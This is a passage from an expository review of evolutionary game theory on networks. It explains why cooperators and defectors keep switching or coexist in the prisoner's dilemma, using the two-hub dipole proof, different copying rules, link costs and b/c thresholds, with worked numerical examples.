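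The agreement covers where switching occurs but not how long it lasts. Segovia-Martin counted a player as oscillating if its last two strategies differed, so a player who repeatedly cooperated twice and then defected twice would count as consistent half the time. The runs also stopped after 100 steps, whereas the work on scale-free networks recorded 10,000 rounds. Players with equal degrees were still switching at step 100, but this could be either permanent switching or a slow approach to a fixed pattern.

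## A two-hub network where switching never stops

A simulation can show that players are still switching after 10,000 rounds, but it can't show that they will never stop. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, proved that switching is permanent in what they call the dipole network, where two hubs with opposite strategies compete for the same neighbours. These neighbours keep switching between the two strategies. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues gave the same proof that year.

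We can call these shared neighbours the audience. It has n members, who may be linked to one another in any way. The defecting hub is linked to every member of the audience and to nobody else. The cooperating hub is also linked to every member of the audience, and it has a group of its own, whose players may be linked to one another but not to the audience.

Everyone plays with all their neighbours, and then all players update their strategies simultaneously by the payoff-gap rule. At the start, one hub defects, the other hub and its whole group cooperate, and the audience can have any mixture of strategies.

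### Why neither hub ever changes

A cooperating audience member with j cooperating neighbours within the audience earns j from them and 1 from the cooperating hub, for a total of j + 1 if S = 0 and less if S is negative. The defecting hub is linked to the same j neighbours and to the member itself, so it earns at least T(j + 1). Since T is above 1, the defecting hub always earns more than any cooperator it could copy. Under the payoff-gap rule, players never copy someone who earned less, so the defecting hub defects forever.

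The cooperating hub could only switch by copying a defector in the audience. Let k be the largest number of links that any audience member has to other members. A defector earns T from the cooperating hub and at most Tk from the rest of the audience, so it earns at most T(k + 1). The cooperating hub's worst round is one in which the whole audience defects. It then earns 1 from each member of its own group and S from each of the n audience members. The hub is safe if this is still more than the richest defector could earn, which means that

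size of own group > T(k + 1) − S·n

With S = 0, T = 1.5 and k = 4, the right-hand side is 7.5, so a group of eight is enough for an audience of any size. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a defector can earn 7.5 only if four of its neighbours cooperate, and the hub also earns 1 from each of those four. If we count those payoffs, a group of four is enough.

When S is negative, each defector in the audience lowers the cooperating hub's payoff. With S = −0.1 and an audience of 4,000, the hub needs a group of at least 408.

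The players in the group have only cooperating neighbours as long as their hub cooperates, so they never change either. The condition puts no upper limit on how many links players have, provided the group is large enough. This differs from the rule b/c > k, which Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for weak selection and a different update rule.

Floría and colleagues also extended the proof to part of the snowdrift game, where S is positive. The defecting hub remains ahead if T > 1 + S(k + 1). At T = 1.5 and k = 4, this holds for any positive S below 0.1.

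### Why the audience never settles

One hub always cooperates and the other always defects, so the network can reach neither absorbing state. The audience cannot freeze in a mixture either. Both hubs have higher payoffs than the audience members, so a defector in the audience may pick the cooperating hub and copy it, and a cooperator may pick the defecting hub and copy it. A member that picks the hub already playing its strategy stays as it is.

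Every member therefore has some chance of cooperating and some chance of defecting in the next round, whatever the others are doing. Since all members update at once, any of the audience's 2ⁿ arrangements (1,024 for an audience of ten) can follow any other in one step. Even total defection can turn into total cooperation, although this is extremely unlikely.

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices with positive entries, the audience has exactly one long-run distribution. Over a long enough time, the audience spends a fixed fraction of rounds in each arrangement, regardless of its starting mixture. Total defection is one of the arrangements, so the audience will eventually reach it, but it will also leave again.

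### An audience without internal links

The model is simple enough to solve when audience members have no links to one another, so that each member's only neighbours are the two hubs. We assume S = 0, a large audience, and a group that is much smaller than the audience but still large enough to protect the cooperating hub. Let c be the share of the audience that cooperates.

The defecting hub earns Tcn. A cooperator in the audience picks this hub half the time, and its own payoff of 1 is negligible compared with the hub's. The payoff-gap rule divides the payoff difference by Tn, because the hub has n links, so the cooperator switches to defection with probability c/2 per step.

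The cooperating hub earns about cn. A defector picks it half the time, and the rule again divides by about Tn, so the defector switches to cooperation with probability c/(2T).

The share of cooperators is steady when equal numbers switch in each direction:

c × c/2 = (1 − c) × c/(2T)

This gives c = 1/(T + 1), or 40% at T = 1.5.

The same probabilities determine how long a member keeps a strategy. A member that switches with probability p in every step waits 1/p steps on average. With c = 1/(T + 1), a spell of cooperation lasts 2(T + 1) steps on average and a spell of defection lasts 2T(T + 1) steps. At T = 1.5, these are 5 and 7.5 steps, so the member cooperates for an average of 5 steps in a 12.5-step cycle, which is again 40%. The formulas agree at every T, since 2(T + 1) divided by 2(T + 1) + 2T(T + 1) is 1/(1 + T).

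We can also check the result by counting players. Suppose the audience has 4,000 members, 1,600 of them cooperate, and the cooperating hub's own group has eight members. At T = 1.5, the defecting hub earns 2,400 and the cooperating hub earns 1,608. One in five cooperators, or 320 players, switches to defection. About 13.4% of the 2,400 defectors, also about 320 players, switch to cooperation.

| T | Share cooperating | Average cooperation spell | Average defection spell |
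|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45% | 4.4 steps | 5.3 steps |
| 1.5 | 40% | 5 steps | 7.5 steps |
| 2 | 33% | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| 3 | 25% | 8 steps | 24 steps |

As T rises, cooperation becomes rarer, but each spell of cooperation lasts longer. The defecting hub's income is proportional to T, and the copying rule divides by T, so T cancels and the rate at which cooperators copy the hub depends on the share of cooperators. When that share is lower, the hub earns less and cooperators copy it more slowly.

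Spell lengths vary a lot around these averages. At T = 1.5, one cooperation spell in five ends after a single step, and about one in 90 lasts longer than 20 steps, compared with about one defection spell in 17. In a recording of 10,000 rounds, like those Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues used to classify players as permanent or switching, each audience member would go through about 800 full cycles.

The total number of cooperators hardly changes while members keep switching. Floría and colleagues show that it varies as if each member cooperated independently with probability c. For 4,000 members at T = 1.5, this gives a standard deviation of about 31 members, or 0.8%. This steady-level coexistence is provably permanent in this network.

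The unique long-run distribution is also simple in this case. All arrangements with the same number of cooperators are equally likely, and adding one cooperator makes an arrangement T times less likely. Formulas of this kind describe how atoms are spread over energy levels at a given temperature, which is why Floría and colleagues write of a "social temperature".

Making the cooperating hub's group larger helps cooperation only a little. At T = 1.5, the paper's equation gives a cooperating share of 50% if the group is as large as the audience, and 55% if it is infinitely larger. A larger group raises the hub's income, but it also gives the hub more links, and the payoff-gap rule divides by the number of links.

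### Adding links inside the audience

The proof holds for any links within the audience, but the amount of cooperation depends on them. If every member is linked to every other, the cooperating hub needs a group larger than Tn, or at least 1,501 players for an audience of 1,000 at T = 1.5. A member of this audience compares itself with a hub only about twice in 1,000 steps. Otherwise it compares itself with other members, among whom defectors earn more. As the audience grows, its behaviour approaches the replicator equation, under which cooperation dwindles away. Switching still never stops in a finite audience, but almost everyone defects almost all the time.

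Floría and colleagues simulated an intermediate case with S = 0 and 4,000 audience members, each linked to four others chosen at random. They varied T and the size of the cooperating hub's group relative to the audience. They compared the results with a mean-field approximation, which assumes that the share of cooperators among each member's neighbours equals the share in the whole audience.

The approximation worked when the group was large relative to the audience. As the group became relatively small, the simulated fluctuations in cooperation developed a peak at a critical value of T, and the approximation did not reproduce this peak. The approximation gives the fluctuations expected when members switch independently, so the peak means that members were changing strategy together more often than they would if they switched independently.

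This happens because each member has six neighbours in this network and so seldom compares itself with a hub. When cooperation is rare, the cooperating hub also earns little and seldom wins the comparison.

Suppose that T = 2 and 1% of the audience cooperates. A typical cooperator has no cooperating neighbours in the audience and earns 1 from the cooperating hub. Each of its four defecting neighbours earns T from the hub and T from the cooperator, for a total of 4. The cooperator copies one of them with probability 1/6 per step, so it lasts about six steps. If the hub's own group has 40 players, a defector copies the hub about once in 600 steps. These rates roughly balance when 1% of the audience cooperates, so the cooperating hub's influence alone can maintain a few isolated cooperators.

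Small groups of cooperators can survive at lower T. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 3, including the hub's contribution, while a typical defecting neighbour earns 2T, so that neighbour cannot invade if T is below 1.5. Such groups form by chance, and they grow if they last until members next copy the cooperating hub. More cooperation raises the hub's income, which makes more members copy it, and larger groups are harder to invade. Below the critical T, this feedback sustains a high level of cooperation even if the hub's own group is very small.

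Averaging leaves out the chance clusters that protect cooperators at low T. It also understates the threat to an isolated cooperator at high T, because it gives a defecting neighbour only the average number of cooperating neighbours, even though that defector always has at least one, the isolated cooperator itself. In the example with T = 2 and a group of 40, the mean-field equation gives about 9% cooperation and the direct calculation gives roughly 1%.

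Floría and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing, and are confident that the critical point exists. Strictly, only infinitely large systems have phase transitions, and the simulations they plot all have an audience of 4,000. The peak is good evidence that the audience behaves differently above and below the critical T, but showing that the fluctuations diverge would require simulations with several audience sizes. The proof of permanent switching holds on both sides of the critical T, whether or not the change is a true phase transition.

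### The same network under other copying rules

The proof relies on players never copying someone who earned less, so it does not hold under the Fermi rule. A rule that respects this restriction can also change the outcome. Suppose players instead copy their highest-earning neighbour, and the audience has 4,000 members who are not linked to each other. Let T = 1.5 and S = 0, with a group of eight. Every audience member then copies whichever hub earned more. If the whole audience cooperates, the defecting hub earns 6,000 and the cooperating hub earns 4,008, so the whole audience defects in the next round. The defecting hub then earns nothing and the cooperating hub still earns 8 from its group, so the whole audience cooperates again. The audience alternates between total cooperation and total defection forever, instead of keeping a steady level of cooperation.

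That result also depends on everyone updating together. If one player updates at a time, the audience moves towards the point where both hubs earn the same, which is 24 each at 16 cooperators. Cooperation in the audience therefore stays around 0.4%, compared with 40% under the payoff-gap rule on the same network with the same payoffs.

In *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs*, Epperlein and Švígler (2018) proved a more general result about copying the best. Players all update at the same time and compare average earnings per link instead of totals. For almost any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and two other types of game, they showed how to build a network on which strategies repeat in a cycle of any chosen length.

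The network for the prisoner's dilemma contains a row of groups, of which only the first cooperates at the start. Cooperation spreads along the row by one group per step. All the groups except the first are linked to one defecting hub, whose average payoff rises as more of them cooperate. Once this payoff exceeds 1, the most a cooperator can earn on average, the hub converts all these groups back to defection at once. The first group has no link to the hub and keeps cooperating, so the process starts again.

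As in the dipole network, defection does well only while cooperation is spreading, and a protected group of cooperators allows cooperation to recover. Epperlein and Švígler emphasise that their constructions rely on being free to choose the network. They leave open which payoffs allow such cycles when every player has the same number of neighbours.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these results depend on the network, because differences in payoffs between players are not enough to keep a population switching. In *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, Fu and Ramazi (2020) studied finite populations in which everyone meets everyone, payoffs can differ between players, and players copy the top earner one at a time. They proved that the population always settles if every player's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Endless fluctuation requires some players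 who do best by choosing the opposite of what most others choose, as in the snowdrift game.

A simpler way to prevent uniformity is to assume that some individuals never change. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) does this in an opinion model without payoffs, where a small fraction of stubborn voters prevents consensus. The hubs in the dipole network have the same effect on their neighbors, but they follow the same rule as every other node, and only their payoffs keep them from changing.

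### Hubs that nobody placed by hand

Floría and colleagues chose both the links and the hubs' starting strategies. If the cooperating hub has a group of eight and each player starts with a random strategy, one run in 1,024 gives both hubs and the whole group the starting strategies the proof requires. Other starting strategies may lead to the same situation or to a uniform population.

It also matters that the hubs are not linked. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, simulated two hubs with opposite strategies at T = 1.5. Each hub had about 50 neighbours of its own, all initially cooperators. When the hubs were linked, the defecting hub converted its neighbours, lost its payoff and then copied the cooperating hub, and cooperation took over. When ten players stood between the hubs instead, the defecting hub survived, and cooperation among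 these ten fluctuated around 50%.

The 50% figure is an average over 1,000 runs, so it does not show how often each of the ten players switched. Li and colleagues explain the switching with a single player between the hubs, but by their formulas that player would cooperate about 99% of the time. It copies the cooperating hub, which earns about 50, far more readily than the defecting hub, which earns 1.5. Unlike in the dipole network, the defecting hub in their case has only a few neighbours who ever cooperate, so those neighbours are very slow to copy it.

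Networks that grow during the game can form similar structures without being designed to. In *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) let newcomers join and link preferentially to players with high payoffs, until the network had 4,000 players with a mean degree of 4. Half the newcomers were cooperators, so defecting hubs kept earning payoffs from them. After growth stopped, the players continued to use the payoff-gap rule.

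At T = 2.2, most players with few links cooperated after 10,000 steps, but some hubs were still defecting after 10 million. Defecting hubs almost never occurred at low T and became common as T rose. They were linked mainly to cooperators with few links, while the cooperating hubs were linked to one another and to many such players. This structure resembles the dipole network, and Poncela and colleagues use the proof for that network to explain why the defecting hubs survive.

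They also found that cooperators and defectors with the same number of links earned very similar amounts, which makes copying slow. A hub that changes slowly will still change eventually, unlike a hub in a dipole network, which never will.

The proof may not carry over to the grown networks, because it needs the defecting hub to earn more than every cooperating neighbour in every possible round. Suppose an audience member is linked to two cooperating hubs instead of one. If it is the only cooperator in the audience in some round, it earns 2 from these hubs, while the defecting hub earns only T. If T is below 2, the defecting hub can then copy it and become a cooperator. At T = 2.2, the defecting hub cannot copy a member linked to two cooperating hubs, but it can copy one linked to three. In a large audience, such a round is so unlikely that no simulation would reach it, but the coexistence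 is no longer strictly permanent.

The uniqueness of the long-run distribution also depends on the dipole design, in which every audience member is linked to both hubs and can change strategy in any round. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues point out that in a general network, a switching player may at times have no chance of changing, because none of its neighbours with the other strategy earns more. In such networks, we cannot assume that different starting mixtures lead to the same long-run behaviour.

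## How hubs and link costs decide between coexistence and takeover

In the two-hub network, cooperation and defection both last because neither hub can ever change strategy. In an ordinary scale-free network, hubs can change, and their neighbours tend to follow them. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) found that copying in a prisoner's dilemma leads to coexistence if all players have the same number of neighbours, but tends to end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting on scale-free networks. This seems to conflict with the simulations by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in which both strategies survived on scale-free networks throughout 10,000 recorded rounds.

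### The average gradient of selection

The gradient of selection is the probability that the next update adds a cooperator minus the probability that it removes one. In a well-mixed population, it depends only on how many players cooperate. On a network, it also depends on which players cooperate, so Pinheiro and colleagues averaged it over many simulated arrangements with the same number of cooperators.

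We can calculate the gradient for one arrangement in the seven-player network. Ana is linked to everyone, Ben and Cleo are also linked to each other, and only Ben and Cleo defect. Pinheiro and colleagues set S = 1 − T, so T = 1.5 gives S = −0.5. Ana then earns 3, and Ben and Cleo earn 1.5 each. Under the Fermi rule with α = 1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 1.5 more with probability 0.82 and one who earned 1.5 less with probability 0.18.

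If Ben updates, he picks Ana half the time, so he becomes a cooperator with probability 0.41. The same is true of Cleo. If Ana updates, she picks a defector a third of the time, so she becomes a defector with probability 0.06. The other four players can copy only Ana, so they cannot change. Each player is equally likely to update next, so the gradient is (0.41 + 0.41 − 0.06)/7, or about 0.11. If all seven players were linked to one another, each defector would earn 7.5 and each cooperator 3, and the gradient would be −0.23.

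Pinheiro and colleagues used networks of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4. For each type of network, they ran 20 million simulations on 1,000 randomly generated networks, starting from every possible number of cooperators. Each simulation lasted 100,000 updates, or about 100 per player.

On networks with equal degrees, the gradient at α = 1 was negative when there were very few cooperators, positive over a middle range, and negative again above that range. The upper end of the range is a stable balance point. If cooperation rises above it, defectors find more cooperators to exploit and cooperation falls back. The balance point was lower at higher T. The population stays near this point for a very long time before one strategy takes over.

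The balance point takes time to appear. At T = 1.01 and α = 0.1, the gradient was at first negative for every share of cooperators, because a random start scatters them across the network. Cooperation fell from 50% until copying had grouped the remaining cooperators together, then settled at the newly formed balance point.

Scale-free networks had an unstable balance point instead. Cooperation tended to spread to nearly everyone above that point and to disappear below it. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs at T = 1.25 and α = 10 that both started with 50% cooperators, one ending in total cooperation and the other in total defection. The unstable point moved down over time, so cooperation took over if enough cooperators survived the early rounds.

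At α = 10, players with few links copy one another almost at random, but they still follow hubs. A player copies a neighbour who earned 2 more with probability 0.55 and a hub that earned 40 more with probability 0.98. Whichever strategy occupies the hubs therefore has a large advantage. High noise is probably not the whole explanation, because *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (2012) reports that strongly heterogeneous networks keep this pattern when the strength of selection changes, whereas networks whose nodes have similar degrees are very sensitive to such changes.

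### Takeover under one copying rule, mixtures under another

The two findings are compatible because they come from different copying rules. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues used the payoff-gap rule, under which a core of cooperators can remain cooperators permanently. This cannot happen under the Fermi rule, which Pinheiro and colleagues used.

Pinheiro and colleagues note that rules like the payoff-gap rule can cause "deadlocks" on scale-free networks, in which the population stops just short of full cooperation. This fits the results of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues for T below 1.7, but not those for T between 2 and 2.9, where most players kept switching strategies. A better explanation for the mixtures in that range is that hubs don't copy players who earn less, so they can keep converting neighbours who have defected.

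Some apparent mixtures may also be unfinished takeovers. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) reports one run at T = 1.5 under the payoff-gap rule, with players updating one at a time. The last defecting hub became a cooperator after about 16,000 rounds. Its neighbours soon followed, and cooperation rose sharply to a new steady level. A researcher who checked for a trend over 1,000 earlier rounds could easily have concluded that the population had already settled.

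An intermediate average level of cooperation can also occur without coexistence. In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) varied how unequal the degrees were in networks of 1,000 players under the Fermi rule. In some conditions, the average was about one half because the populations were equally likely to end up all cooperating or all defecting.

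In those conditions, the hubs' initial strategies strongly predicted the outcome, while those of players with fewer links predicted it only weakly. Cooperation also needed enough cooperators elsewhere in the network. At α of about 3.3, the range of T in which cooperators always won was widest when degrees were somewhat more unequal than in a Barabási–Albert network. With still more unequal degrees, the result depended increasingly on which strategies a few hubs happened to start with.

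### Adding or averaging payoffs

Hubs have this influence because most models sum a player's payoffs over all its links. Suppose a cooperating hub has 20 links, 15 of them to cooperators. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, whose other neighbour also defects. At T = 1.5, the hub earns 15 and the defector earns 1.5. Under the payoff-gap rule, if the defector picks the hub for comparison, it copies the hub with probability 0.45.

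If we instead divide each player's payoff by its number of links, both players earn 0.75 and the defector never copies the hub. If the defector's second neighbour also cooperated, the defector would average 1.5, while a cooperator averages at most 1 however many links it has.

Szolnoki and colleagues varied payoffs gradually between totals and averages on Barabási–Albert networks with a mean degree of 4, defining a player's payoff as w times its total plus (1 − w) times its average. At w = 1, cooperation dominated across the range they studied, from T = 1 to T = 2. At w = 0, it practically died out above T = 1.2, much as it does on networks with equal degrees.

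As w decreased, the hubs' advantage disappeared more slowly than average cooperation did. At w = 0.1, the cooperating hub in our example still has a payoff of 2.2, compared with 0.8 for the defector. In the simulations at T = 1.5, cooperators held most of the hubs until w was almost zero, even when cooperation elsewhere had fallen sharply, though hubs lost to defectors more often as w decreased. At w = 0, the usual direction of copying reversed, and only players with few links could pass on their strategies.

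Intermediate values of w therefore produced coexistence with frequent switching. Szolnoki and colleagues found that as w decreased from 1 to 0, the overall switching rate rose and then fell, roughly in proportion to the product of the cooperator and defector shares. This product is largest when the two strategies are equally common.

The advantage of adding payoffs over averaging them also depends on players' average number of links. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) started all 5,000 players as defectors and let random strategy changes introduce cooperators. As the mean degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell when payoffs were added and rose when they were averaged, so the difference narrowed. When payoffs are added, having few links helps a lone cooperator found a group because it faces fewer defectors. When payoffs are averaged, having more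 links makes rare cooperators more likely to meet.

Ichinose and Sayama attribute the large effect of adding payoffs, rather than averaging them, to cooperating hubs. Most of their simulations used S = 0, so a cooperator who met a defector earned nothing but lost nothing. When they used a game with a benefit and a cost, in which cooperators lose something to every defector, cooperation survived only in a narrow range of payoffs, whether they were added or averaged.

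### A cost for every link

Maintaining a relationship takes time or effort, so a model might subtract a cost h from both players' payoffs for each link. If payoffs are averaged, this lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount and doesn't affect the outcome. If they are added, hubs lose far more than other players. The table applies this to the same cooperating hub and defector.

| Payoff method | Hub with 20 links | Defector with 2 links |
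|---|---|---|
| Added, no link cost | 15 | 1.5 |
| Averaged | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Added, h = 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Added, h = 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Added, h = 1 | −5 | −0.5 |

The hub loses its advantage when the link cost equals what the two players earn per link, which is 0.75 here. At higher costs, the player with fewer links does better and the hub may copy it. If more of the hub's neighbours defect, it loses its advantage at a lower cost.

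In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) tested link costs on Barabási–Albert networks and on random networks with equal degrees. Each network had 5,000 players and a mean degree of 8, and players used the payoff-gap rule for 5,000 rounds. Costs had no effect in the equal-degree networks. In the Barabási–Albert networks, the results fell into three ranges.

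When the link cost h was below 0.24, hubs earned the most and cooperation benefited from them. Between 0.24 and about 2, earnings fell with the number of links, and hubs switched strategies more often than other players. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperation than equal-degree ones for T up to 1.4, but only up to 1.1 at h = 0.6. At h = 1, they no longer had an advantage.

At costs above about 2, cooperation was still close to its starting share of 50% after 5,000 rounds, whatever the value of T. Players with few links lost the least, so they seldom copied anyone, and some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda expected cooperation to fall eventually. The two strategies coexisted here only because change was extremely slow.

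Subtracting a link cost from every payoff leaves the difference between cooperating and defecting unchanged, yet it changes the outcome on a heterogeneous network. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) treats this sensitivity as a flaw of adding payoffs together and proposes a way of combining them that avoids it. Cooperation under this method resembled cooperation under added payoffs, but to a lesser degree, especially on scale-free networks. This suggests that part of the hubs' effect does not depend on the arbitrary choice of the zero point for payoffs.

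The outcome also depends on whether cooperators pay a cost for each neighbour or a single cost, however many neighbours they have. McAvoy and colleagues compared these two schemes, which differ only by a rescaling when all players have the same number of neighbours. In their network with six core players linked to everyone, where players update by comparing themselves with one random neighbour, the critical b/c approached 23 as the periphery grew if cooperators paid for each neighbour, but 0 if they paid once.

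### Moving between two levels of cooperation

A link cost can also make the whole population alternate between two levels of cooperation. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) simulated 10,000 players with a mean degree of 4 and summed each player's payoffs. The players used the Fermi rule with very low noise, α = 0.01. In one update out of 1,000, a player ignored payoffs and switched to the other strategy, so the population could not get stuck in total cooperation or total defection.

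Each simulation started with a random half of the players cooperating and ran for 100,000 rounds, followed by 1,000 rounds of recording. Each combination of T and link cost had 1,000 runs. At low costs, almost everyone cooperated. As the cost rose, cooperation fell abruptly to a much lower level at which both strategies survived. The drop came at a cost of 0.58 when T = 1.1, and at lower costs when T was higher. This is close to Masuda's results, in which scale-free networks kept an advantage only up to T = 1.1 at a cost of 0.6, even though the two studies used different copying rules and mean degrees.

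Near the critical cost, the distribution of the share of cooperators had two peaks, one near full cooperation and one at the lower level. The population stayed near one peak for a long time, then moved to the other and later returned. The whole system shifted in this way even though each player uses one strategy with all its neighbours.

The study attributes these moves to hubs. When a cooperating hub switches to defection by chance, its high payoff makes its neighbours copy it, and the change can spread through the network. A hub updates about once per round, so it switches at random, ignoring payoffs, about once in 1,000 rounds, and this rate does not depend on population size. This may explain why the average time spent near each level did not grow with the number of players.

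In many physical systems with two such states, the time between moves grows with the size of the system, and an infinitely large system would stay in one state. The simulations suggest that this does not happen here, and that the moves can go on forever in a finite population, but only if the cost lies within a certain range. That range was narrower in larger populations.

The study also compared the simulations with a pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks the share of cooperators and the share of links between two cooperators. At T = 1.1, the equations put the sudden fall between costs of 0.5901 and 0.5902, close to the simulated value. But they predicted almost total defection above the critical cost, where the simulations showed coexistence. The equations are deterministic, so they cannot reproduce the moves between levels.

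### When the payoffs change slowly

Without random changes of strategy, a population may stay at whichever of two levels of cooperation it reached first. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, tested this by raising and lowering T in small steps, letting the population settle after each step and keeping the players' strategies from one step to the next. They used the payoff-gap rule, S = 0 and networks of 120,000 players, large enough for the population to come close to an absorbing state without reaching it.

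On networks where all players have the same degree, the level of cooperation at a given T was the same whether T was rising or falling. On Erdős–Rényi networks, it was also the same if the change in T was reversed while both strategies were still common, but it differed if cooperation first came within about 0.2 percentage points (about 240 players) of 0% or 100%.

The core of permanent cooperators explains the difference. As T rose from a state of nearly full cooperation on an Erdős–Rényi network, one large core resisted defectors until about T = 1.16. It then broke up, and at T = 1.23 there were about 160 separate cores. By T = 1.8, only one small core was left. When T fell again, this core was too small to benefit much from the cooperators around it, so it did not grow much until about T = 1.6. At about T = 1.5, cooperation reached the level it had at the same T during the rise. Below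 1.23, it was again lower than during the rise, because the separate cores joined up more slowly than the large core had broken apart.

Only about 5% of the 5,000 scale-free networks showed a clear difference between the routes. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspected that the others had not come close enough to a uniform state, so they added a rule that kept a small minimum number of cooperators and defectors in the population, which let the networks get closer. All 100 networks tested with this rule showed a strong difference. In the 5% that had shown a difference without the rule, cooperation returned to 99.9% only after T fell below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

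In a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, the level of cooperation can depend on past payoffs as well as present ones, but mainly after one strategy has almost disappeared. This dependence appears to require unequal degrees but not hubs, since it also occurs on Erdős–Rényi networks, which have none.

### Thresholds for unequal degrees

When every player has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation under death–birth updating if b/c > k. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for any network, assuming weak selection and averaged payoffs. They compare a cooperator with the players two steps away, because these compete with it for the place left when a neighbour dies.

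Suppose the population takes a time D on average to become uniform. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average total times for which a player's strategy differs from that of a player reached by one, two or three random steps along links. Random steps more often start from players with many links. The cooperator pays c throughout D and receives b from a neighbour for a time D − t₁. The rival two steps away pays c for D − t₂ and receives b for D − t₃. The cooperator does better on average if

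−cD + b(D − t₁) > −c(D − t₂) + b(D − t₃)

D cancels, which leaves b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁), provided t₃ > t₁. The three times can be calculated from how long two random walkers on the network take to meet.

For a network of N players with equal degrees, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. With 100 players and k = 4, the threshold b/c is 98/23, or about 4.3, and it approaches 4 as the population grows. In a star, where the only links join one hub to every other player, random steps alternate between the hub and another player. One step and three steps therefore lead to the same result, so t₃ equals t₁ and no b/c is high enough. Joining two large stars by a link between their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5.

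Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. About 71% of the networks could favour cooperation at some b/c, and in all of these the threshold was above the mean degree. The threshold depends on more than the degrees, since two networks of six players can both have the degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 but different thresholds.

An approximation by Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, shows the effect of unequal degrees more directly. They measure variation by η, the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree, which is 1 if all degrees are equal. When all links have the same strength, their formula reduces to

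critical b/c = (N − 2η) / (N/mean degree − 2η)

A higher η raises the threshold. For 100 players with a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 4.3 if all degrees are equal and 4.6 at η = 2.07, the value for one of their scale-free networks. For a karate club with 34 members and 77 links, they calculated a threshold of 7.35, compared with about 5.8 if all degrees were equal. In a population of 10,000, raising η from 1 to 2.07 hardly changes the threshold. The formula also gives the exact result for a star, where the denominator is zero. But it gives the same answer for any two networks with the same degrees, so it misses the differences that Allen and colleagues found.

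Unequal degrees do not always raise the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that networks with more varied degrees did better than equal-degree ones when links between players with few neighbours were strengthened and links between hubs were weakened. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) found that when players learned from only some of the people they played with, the threshold fell as the number of people each player learned from became more unequal.

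Like the rule b/c > k, these thresholds compare the chances of takeover, so we cannot infer from them whether both strategies persist together. The time D that the population spends in a mixture cancels out of the calculation, so populations on two networks with the same threshold could remain mixed for very different lengths of time.

Cooperators and defectors can also coexist where no threshold exists. Under the copying rule that Pinheiro and colleagues used, weak selection never favours cooperation on networks where every node has the same degree, but both strategies still survived there for a very long time under stronger selection.

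## Sudden jumps in cooperation on online and changing networks

The share of cooperators can jump suddenly even while the payoffs and the network stay fixed. Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, observed this when they simulated the T version of the game on networks of real contacts from two internet communities (Pussokram and Nioki), a record of email exchanges, and a karate club. They added up each player's payoffs. All players updated at once by copying the best neighbour, except that with a small probability, the flip rate, a player took the opposite strategy instead. The table shows the settings of their sample runs.

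| Network | Players | Links | Mean degree | T | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pussokram | 29,341 | 115,684 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nioki | 50,259 | 239,452 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Email | 40,346 | 58,224 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Karate club | 34 | 78 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1 in 100 |

At these rates, about three players flip per round on Pussokram and about 50 on Nioki. In the karate club, about one player flips every three rounds.

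### Preferred levels of cooperation

On regular networks, cooperation under this rule only fluctuates slightly or oscillates rapidly. On the real networks, it stayed near one level for a while, then jumped to another, with brief spikes up and down. To find the most common levels, Holme and colleagues ran 100 million rounds at T = 1.35 with a flip rate of 1 in 1,000 and counted how often each share of cooperators occurred. The histograms had distinct peaks.

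The positions and relative heights of these peaks did not depend on the flip rate. We would expect this if single flips trigger the steps in both directions, because halving the flip rate would then halve the rate of every step and leave the fraction of time spent at each level unchanged.

Many short runs also gave the same histogram as one long run. Because any player may switch strategy in any round, the population has a single long-run distribution and no absorbing state, as does the audience of the two-hub network. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist permanently in the strict sense, though one can greatly outnumber the other. Most of the time, almost everyone in the karate club defected.

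On Pussokram, defectors earned much more when cooperation was low, and cooperators earned much more when it was high. At the low levels, about 40% of all links joined a cooperator to a defector, and about 95% of the cooperators formed one connected group. Holme and colleagues conclude that many defectors were exploiting well-connected cooperators.

### A two-round cycle in the karate club

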